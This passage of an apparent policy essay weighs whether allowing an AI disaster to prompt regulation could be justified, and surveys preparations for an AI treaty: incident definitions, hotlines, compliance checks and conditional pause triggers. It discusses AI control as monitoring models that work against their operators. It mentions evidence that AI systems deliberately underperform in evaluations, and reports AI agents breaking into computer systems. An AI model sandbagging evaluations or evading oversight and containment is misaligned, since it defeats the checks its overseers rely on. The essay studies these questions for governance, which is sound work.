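Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have a serious case for accepting a limited disaster. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. A bystander can save only the village. If the attacks are independent, the bystander should obviously save it. They add that the choice becomes harder if losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Counting only lives, losing the village would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of saving both the town and the city by about half a percentage point. A bystander who refuses to consider this should have to justify that refusal to the 430,000 people who live there.

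With human extinction at stake, the required improvement is even smaller, at 0.0125 percentage points for a disaster that kills a million people. But if the disaster raised the risk of extinction by the same amount, for instance by setting off a race, the expected loss would double. Informed people disagree about whether a disaster would raise or lower the risk, so the result depends mostly on a guess, while the million deaths are certain. Expected values allow for uncertainty, but they will still mislead if that guess is wrong, and people who have wanted a treaty for years may well overrate the chance that a disaster would bring one.

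The calculation also compares the disaster with doing nothing, although the people making the comparison could be working for an agreement directly. Hoping does not make a disaster more likely, so even by consequentialist standards it achieves nothing. Only someone who could cause or prevent the disaster faces a real trade-off. Nobody could trust a safety engineer who might allow an accident because it seemed useful, and many consequentialists would still want anyone in that position to follow a firm rule against letting people die for a theory, because people would often misjudge which deaths were worthwhile.

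### Double effect and using people as means

Many people think that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral philosophy, is one attempt to say which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, someone may be permitted to cause a death as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but not to kill an innocent person as a means to that end. In a common example, a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people living nearby, may be justified. A pilot who bombs the same people to terrify the enemy into surrender is not, even if the death toll is the same and the war ends just as soon.

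The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century and lists four conditions. The end and the means must both be justified, the person must not intend the bad effect, and the good must be in proportion to the bad. Someone who causes an AI disaster to bring about a treaty intends the deaths, like the pilot who bombs civilians, because the deaths are supposed to frighten governments. A large benefit cannot excuse him, because he has to meet all four conditions.

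The doctrine mainly concerns harm that people cause, but the same distinction helps with harm they fail to prevent. Suppose two researchers leave the same fault unrepaired. The first has a repair but hides it so that the public will see the fault. The second never wrote a repair because she was working on a more dangerous fault. If the fault then harmed nobody, the first researcher's plan would have failed, while the second would be relieved.

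The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised a difficulty for the doctrine of double effect. A pilot who bombs civilians could claim that he needs the enemy only to believe they are dead, so their actual deaths are a side effect. Someone who wants an AI disaster could likewise claim to want only the alarm. *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, in First Things, calls it nonsense to pretend that people do not intend the means they choose. The claim is more believable from someone who would be just as content with a frightening incident that hurt nobody, but that person has no reason to wait for an AI Chernobyl. The doctrine's traditional conditions also require people to achieve the good without the bad if they can. Someone who let a disaster happen would therefore have to show that research, campaigning and diplomacy could not have brought about the treaty.

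The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that people must never treat others merely as means. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to work, but the driver agreed to the job and can leave it. The victims of a deliberate disaster would serve someone's plan without having had a choice. Kant's principle clearly forbids causing a disaster, and it forbids hiding a fix almost as clearly, because that plan also needs people to be hurt. The principle does not forbid someone who tried to prevent a disaster from citing it afterwards in support of new rules, as bereaved families often do. But campaigners would violate the principle if they blamed AI for deaths that AI probably did not cause, because they would be using the dead to support a false claim.

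Some philosophers who accept a ban on harming some people to save others think it gives way when enough lives are at stake, and preventing human extinction is an obvious candidate for an exception. The usual examples assume that the harmful act would certainly save those lives and that nothing else would. Nobody can be sure that a disaster would lead to a treaty, or that a treaty could not be reached without one.

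### Whether fixing small failures removes useful warnings

AI safety researchers face a milder version of this choice in their everyday work. Fixing failures in current systems might remove the visible warnings of a deeper danger but leave the danger in place.

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall now would break a few bones and a fall later would kill her. They apply the same reasoning to AI failures, defined as events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If such a failure is certain, and safety measures only delay it until systems are more powerful, the measures make the outcome worse. The philosophers present this as a puzzle to which they have found no easy answer. They exempt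 measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not help the instruments become more dangerous.

The argument depends heavily on the fall being certain, but safety research might prevent the failure. Some safety measures may also be less like chalk than like handles fixed to the rock, which a falling climber could grab. The philosophers accept that handles could be a great idea, but they generally doubt that safety can keep up with danger, because safety relies on fallible people and great precision, whereas causing damage requires neither.

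They also consider the reply that a more serious first failure might teach people more, or even end all climbing, where a mild one would change nothing. They call the most hopeful version of this reply somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive answer to it. If governments likewise ignore small AI disasters, someone who relies on a disaster to make them act has a reason to prevent the small ones, so that the first to happen is large enough to notice. So hoping for a disaster is not enough to decide whether a researcher should fix a failure.

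Jan Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, makes a more practical case against AI control, meaning methods such as close monitoring for using a model safely even if it is working against its operators. If companies are succeeding in giving models the right goals, Kulveit argues, control makes little difference. If they are failing, control would mostly stop weak systems that the rest of society would have stopped anyway after some visible damage. He thinks that damage would push society to act, whereas a company that stopped a failure privately would issue a vague statement that its safeguards had worked. He compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not the largest ones, so that people feel safe, build houses near the river and suffer more when a great flood comes.

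Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, extends the worry to safety research in general. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to allow a system's release while it has a problem that is obvious to them, such as helping terrorists on request, but they may release a system with obscure problems they haven't noticed. Solving the obvious problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on obvious problems has little or even negative value for preventing extinction, and that making an obscure problem obvious is almost as good as solving it.

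Forum users raised several objections:

- **Fixes may provide evidence.** One critic of Kulveit argued that looking for misbehaviour makes people more likely to find it. Without control, most misbehaviour inside a company might go unnoticed, and a system might do no visible damage until it had a good chance of success.
- **Letting people come to harm is suspect in itself.** Another critic called it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let the world walk into a medium-sized catastrophe, though this critic thought it could also be wrong to prevent one if that made extinction more likely. Kulveit replied that he was not asking anyone to create warning shots. The critic answered that he was asking people not to avert them, like someone who refuses to protect today's houses for fear that others will build more.
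- **Leaders may not wait.** One of Dai's readers recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler".
- **Other people will find a fix.** Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his own work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Critics say that it covers up problems. He replies that developers who lacked this method would use cruder ones, so withholding it would not force them to look deeper. He compares the strategy to opposing a simpler tax system so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

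Dai also applied his argument to a real decision. He had felt uneasy about the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. One reader answered that without Carlsmith, the company's written guidance for its models would be worse and dangerous systems would arrive just as soon. If that is right, Carlsmith's staying away would make the guidance worse without preserving any warning.

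Better evidence could settle some of these disputes. Dai's argument depends on whether leaders delay a system because of an obvious fault. The Pentagon contract suggests they do not, while OpenAI's 2026 pauses suggest they sometimes do. Kulveit's argument depends on whether outsiders learn about failures that companies stop in private. Independent investigators could check this by comparing internal records with public statements. The July 2026 break-ins partly support him, since better containment would have prevented incidents that led to pauses and an open letter. But nobody died in them, so they don't support letting a deadly failure happen.

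Researchers can also test whether a fix hides a deeper problem by training one version of a model without the fix and seeing how it behaves. Christiano notes that developers can still do this after adopting his method. The test would provide much of the warning that a disaster would, without exposing the public to the danger, although a laboratory result would frighten governments less.

Until there is better evidence, the most useful distinction is between withholding a fix and choosing what to research. A researcher who already has a fix for a flaw likely to kill people should release it, because the deaths are foreseeable and the political benefit of a disaster is speculative. She has no similar duty to spend years on obvious problems if she thinks obscure ones matter more. She may also tell colleagues that their research could do more harm than good, but trying to suppress work that would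 save lives is much harder to defend.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others will bear the consequences, could affect anyone who expects a disaster to bring about rules.

A company head who says that only a disaster will bring regulation, but keeps building, gets the profits and prestige of the race while the public bears most of the danger. The company might go bankrupt after a disaster, but Russell's lower estimate of the damage, several hundred billion dollars, is more than most companies could pay. The executive can fairly reply that stopping alone would change little, because rivals would continue. He should still support binding rules in public and publish his company's failures, since he could do both and stay in the race.

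Governments are also tempted to wait. A minister who regulates early upsets companies and voters immediately, whereas a later minister will probably have to deal with the disaster, and many of the victims may live abroad. Waiting is reasonable only if the disaster will reliably lead to good rules. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* analyses possible pandemics, military incidents and cyberattacks, finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will bring an adequate response, and advises policymakers not to wait for one.

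Campaigners do not usually create the risk, so their ethical problem is closer to a conflict of interest. A disaster would prove them right and bring them attention and donations, while other people suffered. Even campaigners who dread a disaster may be tempted to describe an ambiguous incident as worse than it was. Companies have an incentive to play it down, so officials should be wary of both accounts.

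Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether people do less when they expect a rescue. Economists have found that some American households bought less flood insurance after federal disaster grants reached their area. But in a German experiment, people who learned about a way to cool the planet artificially did not spend less on offsetting their own emissions.

The evidence on AI is much thinner. In *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum recalls not being too worried at first because they believed a warning shot would wake politicians up in time. This is one person's memory of a feeling, and it doesn't show that they did less as a result. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an exploratory post on the same forum, says that some people "gesture at" warning shots but almost nobody is working out what to do if one comes. This could be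 because hope is replacing effort, or because few people take the possibility seriously. A survey could ask people in the field how likely they think a useful disaster is and how much they do to promote rules now, though it would have to account for other differences between them.

### What an openly stated hope does to credibility

In September 2000 an American think tank, the Project for the New American Century, published a plan for modernising the armed forces. It predicted that the change would be slow without a catastrophic event "like a new Pearl Harbor". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many readers took this prediction as a wish, and conspiracy theorists quoted it for years as proof that officials had wanted the attacks or helped to arrange them.

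People who say that only a disaster will bring AI rules run the same risk, because few listeners will distinguish between the five attitudes. An advocate who openly hoped for a disaster would fare worse. Opponents could accuse her of exaggerating every incident because she wanted it to be serious, and after a real disaster they could ask whether she had tried to prevent it. She would lose credibility just when governments most needed her advice. If a company head had voiced the same hope, victims' lawyers could use his words in court to show that he had foreseen the harm.

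Safety researchers have the most to lose. Companies let them work on unreleased models because they expect researchers to report and fix the faults they find. If researchers became known for leaving some faults in place as a lesson to the public, companies would have good reason to deny them access, and the researchers could then neither fix faults nor warn anyone about them.

One forum user suggested avoiding the moral discomfort by hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead of warning shots. The new phrase is better only if the person using it would welcome a change of government or a convincing laboratory demonstration as much as a disaster.

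## What can be prepared or agreed before a disaster

People who want binding rules on AI can work on them before a disaster. Governments have sometimes given up a dangerous weapon or activity before it had killed many people. They have also prepared the institutions and guidelines that later let them agree quickly, as the IAEA did before the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

### Three treaties made before a disaster

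| Treaty | Formal proposal | Adopted or signed | In force | What it forbids | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | May 1958 | 1 December 1959 | 23 June 1961 | Military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Any station, at any time |
| Outer Space Treaty | September 1960 | 27 January 1967 | 10 October 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit; national claims to territory in space | Only bases on the Moon and other bodies |
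| Protocol on blinding lasers | 1986 | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 | Laser weapons designed to blind people permanently | None |

Low stakes made the Antarctic Treaty possible. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. But nobody knew of anything there worth a war, and each power mostly wanted to keep the others' bases out. The treaty left the claims unsettled, so no country had to give one up or recognise anyone else's. When mining began to look possible in the 1980s, the members had to negotiate again, and they banned it in 1991. The stakes in AI are already high, but the United States and China could likewise agree on how to handle accidents without settling who should lead.

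Mutual fear played a larger part in the Outer Space Treaty. Neither superpower wanted the other's bombs passing overhead, and neither gave up much, because an orbiting bomb was harder to aim and control than a missile in a silo. The treaty does not restrict missiles that cross space on the way to their targets. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that would travel part of an orbit before dropping its warhead, and American officials accepted that this did not break the treaty. The treaty was also not purely a result of foresight, since an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific had damaged several satellites in July 1962, and the Cuban Missile Crisis came three months later.

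Fear of losing control of AI could bring the same two rivals together, but neither has a substitute it prefers to advanced AI.

The laser ban concerned a weapon with little military value. Sweden and Switzerland proposed the ban in 1986, and the Red Cross brought together doctors and military specialists to study laser injuries. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser at arms fairs. The United States dropped its opposition that year and cancelled a similar weapon of its own. The protocol covers only lasers designed to blind, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these lasers can also blind people by accident.

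The same forum has failed to ban autonomous weapons, which armies find much more useful than blinding lasers. Renata Dwan told Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that UN discussion of autonomous weapons began in 2013. It has already lasted longer than the nine years between the first laser proposal and the protocol.

These three treaties are successes that people remember, so a fair test also has to include failures. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread suffocating gas, which no army had yet used on a large scale. The ban failed as soon as gas looked useful. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, and could argue that a cylinder was not a shell.

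The best prospects for an early AI treaty are therefore narrow promises that require each power to give up little, such as never letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in 2024, and a treaty could make it binding. The three treaties give little reason to expect early limits on training leading systems, which both powers value highly.

### A shared definition of a serious incident

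Governments can prepare for harder agreements without a treaty, first by agreeing which incidents they would have to report. The United States and China did not settle this when they announced their incident channel. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count.

Two analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different views on what would trigger a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026, would meet Triolo's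 test but probably not Chan's, so they might disagree about whether it warranted a call.

The European Union's AI Act already defines a serious incident for the systems it covers, mainly by deaths, injuries, damage and disrupted infrastructure. That definition misses harmless escapes by AI systems, which are the incidents an early warning system most needs to catch. But if a definition is too broad, officials can learn to ignore the reports.

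Governments could easily test whether a definition works by having officials from each country separately classify the same 20 past incidents. If two officials decided by coin toss, they would agree on about ten, so agreement on 12 would mean that their governments interpreted the same wording differently.

### A technical body that rivals trust

After an incident, somebody has to establish what happened. According to The Option Space, the IAEA's staff included nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, a combination that other international bodies generally lacked. The agency had also spent decades building a network of experts whom both Cold War blocs trusted.

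NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* proposes an AI agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and give governments a place to share information about risks, but would not license every model. It could build on an existing network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

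*How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Robinson has also said that AI safety cannot depend on voluntary agreements between companies and a few countries, in a statement published by The Elders, a group of former leaders that she chaired. The precedents are encouraging but uneven. The chemical weapons ban came nearly 70 years after the Geneva Protocol.

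In July 2025 China became the first major power to propose an international AI institution, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. The network of institutes began in 2024 without China. The danger is that each camp ends up with a competent organisation that the other ignores, and that the two publish rival accounts of what caused a disaster. Governments could find out beforehand whether the two sides' findings would conflict by having both test the same open-weight model and compare results. Some disagreement would be normal, since even the American and British institutes described GLM-5.2's hacking ability differently, but a refusal to run the comparison would be a worse sign.

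### A notification line that people test

A notification line lets one government quickly tell another that an incident is an accident. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in November that it is unclear how the American and Chinese governments would assure each other that they were not attacking if AI agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure.

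*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". That habit matters because a crisis line can exist and still go unanswered. In February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The institute, an American non-profit, also runs a project on crisis communications that can survive a conflict.

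Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, since a government can't share information it doesn't have. Each would then need technical staff at its end of the channel. He also thought the channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information.

Regular drills would test these arrangements. Operators of the Cold War hotline exchanged test messages every hour. Frequency matters because a few successes prove little. Twelve monthly drills without a failure would still be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a line that fails about one time in five. Fifty-two weekly drills without a failure would lower that rate to about one in eighteen. Drills on quiet days would still not show that the line works in a crisis. If either government suspended the drills during a dispute over chips, the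 line would probably fail in a crisis too.

### Ways to check compliance

Limits on AI training would need a way to detect cheating, and scientists can develop one before diplomats agree on the limits. In 1976 governments set up a group of seismologists to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. The group ran three worldwide trials of its methods, starting in 1984. Monitoring stations set up under the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests later detected each of North Korea's tests.

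The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* proposes inspecting only the most capable systems, on the IAEA's model, by monitoring computing power. The compute-limit drafts by researchers at MIRI depend on similar methods. For example, researchers have suggested making developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would then pick some intervals at random and repeat that part of the training to see whether the result matches. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 of them would expose it about 95 per cent of the time.

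Inspectors using that method cannot find a training run on chips they don't know about, and companies may resist showing their methods to inspectors who might pass them to a competitor. The best test would be a contest in which one team hides a training run in a group of cooperating data centres and another tries to find it. If the searchers often failed, governments would know not to sign a treaty that relied on such inspections.

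### A draft text

Negotiators could also start from broader models than the compute-limit drafts. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes that states manage AI's global risks, share its benefits and make legitimate decisions about it together. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves detailed limits to later protocols, as the ozone treaties did. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, has proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. Greminger (2026), who spoke at the compact's launch in Geneva, named cybersecurity and biotechnology among the most acute dangers.

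Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the company heads' warnings demand urgent international legal work. Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has helped develop a way to do such work without waiting for governments. During the pandemic, after official talks on cyber operations had stalled, he and other lawyers founded the Oxford Process. They wrote several statements on how existing international law applies to such operations, and more than 100 specialists signed each one, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. The group also plans to address AI. It could, for example, explain what existing law requires of a country when an AI agent running in one of its data centres attacks a foreign hospital.

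Such a statement creates no new duties, but it gives negotiators agreed wording, as the IAEA's guidelines did. A draft fails if nobody but its writers takes it up. It is a sign that a draft is useful if officials from rival governments have argued over its clauses, but there is little public evidence that Chinese or American officials have worked on any of these AI drafts.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

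Governments that will not restrict AI today might agree now to restrict it if specified conditions are met. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has proposed a treaty of this kind, which he discusses in *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025). Countries would agree now to halt dangerous training if AI came too close to the point where people could lose control of it. According to a TIME article on the idea, many people find an immediate global pause politically unpalatable, partly because AGI may still be a long way off.

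Governments that disagree about how likely a trigger is to be reached can still agree in advance to pause if it is. Suppose a pause would cost a country 100 units. A government that sees a 5 per cent chance of reaching the trigger would expect signing to cost it only 5. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance would expect a cost of 60, but it also thinks the pause will probably be needed. The agreement becomes harder to keep when the trigger is close, because the sceptical government then faces the full cost of 100.

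A treaty's design can reduce the temptation to back out. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move. An AI treaty could likewise make a pause automatic and require a vote to cancel it.

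Deciding where to set the trigger is harder. If the dangerous ability doubles every four months, and governments need a year to confirm a test result and stop training, the trigger has to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can be set at about 30 per cent. Governments would also need a reliable measure of the ability. The Option Space mentions evidence that AI systems deliberately underperform when people evaluate them, so a model could pass the trigger unnoticed. Two warning signs would be large differences between scores on different tests, and a government starting to dispute the measure just as its own companies approached the trigger.

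### Prohibiting superintelligence now

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments should go straight to a ban on superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he defines superintelligence as fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. He argues that the slowdown Amodei and others want would only delay the danger. His reason, given in June in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, is that no technical method is in sight for controlling systems much smarter than people.

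Miotti's plan begins with national laws. The British bill, which Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, would ban superintelligence at home and require Britain to champion an international ban. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a similar bill in the US Congress. The United States and its allies would then seek agreements with other countries one at a time. Miotti points to unusually broad support, including an open letter of October 2025 whose signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, to Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama on national security.

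If he is right about the danger, his proposal is the only one here that addresses it fully, since a hotline would not stop anybody from building such a system. It also requires the agreement that is hardest to reach, because the leading powers would have to give up something they value.

### Objections to acting early

Some people object that preparing for a crisis concedes that one is needed. The objection has some merit, because officials who spend a year planning drills are not spending it on limits to AI, and governments may point to a hotline as proof that they have acted. But a treaty signed without a crisis would need the same definitions, inspectors and draft text. The objection is strongest against a trigger that counts deaths, because agreement would then have to wait for a disaster, whereas a trigger based on what AI systems can do in tests could be met without one.

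A second objection is that a treaty now is politically impossible. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, sees no prospect of such a treaty because China would regard it as containment. At the UN in September, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express.

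Supporters of a treaty reply that rivals still reach agreements. NUS's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites recent treaties on cybercrime and ocean protection. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, argues that no country has an interest in losing control of its own military systems. These replies show that agreement on AI is possible, but neither of those treaties required a great power to give up a strategic technology. Chan and Browne are probably right about limits on leading models for the next few years. Their argument does not apply to emergency measures, which the law professor Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, calls perhaps the minimum common ground available.

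Other countries could also start without the two powers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with EU members, to require safety tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. This would give them influence over foreign companies that a declaration would not. But The Indian Express notes that India did not sign this autumn's call by 20 countries and the EU to keep AI under human control. LaForge and Orr want a common plan ready for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027, which would be an early test of whether these countries can act together.

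The third objection, that early rules would be the wrong ones, is the most serious against a ban. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, says that superintelligence has no technical or legal definition and that existing laws already cover fraud and hacking. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that the US bill would forbid traits that, by its sponsors' own account, AI already in use has. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, adds that a ban could block tools for designing vaccines against the pathogens people fear.

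The laser protocol avoided the problem of definition by banning laser weapons designed to blind people, since engineers know whether they are designing one. That approach works badly for AI, because developers often discover what a system can do only after they have trained it. A ban would have to rest on measured abilities or computing power, and both go out of date. This is a good reason to let members change the rules by vote each year, and to start with incident reports, which would remain useful even if experts were wrong about which systems are dangerous. It is a weaker reason to wait, because the rules that governments write in the weeks after a disaster are also likely to be wrong, and governments will have had less time to find the mistakes.
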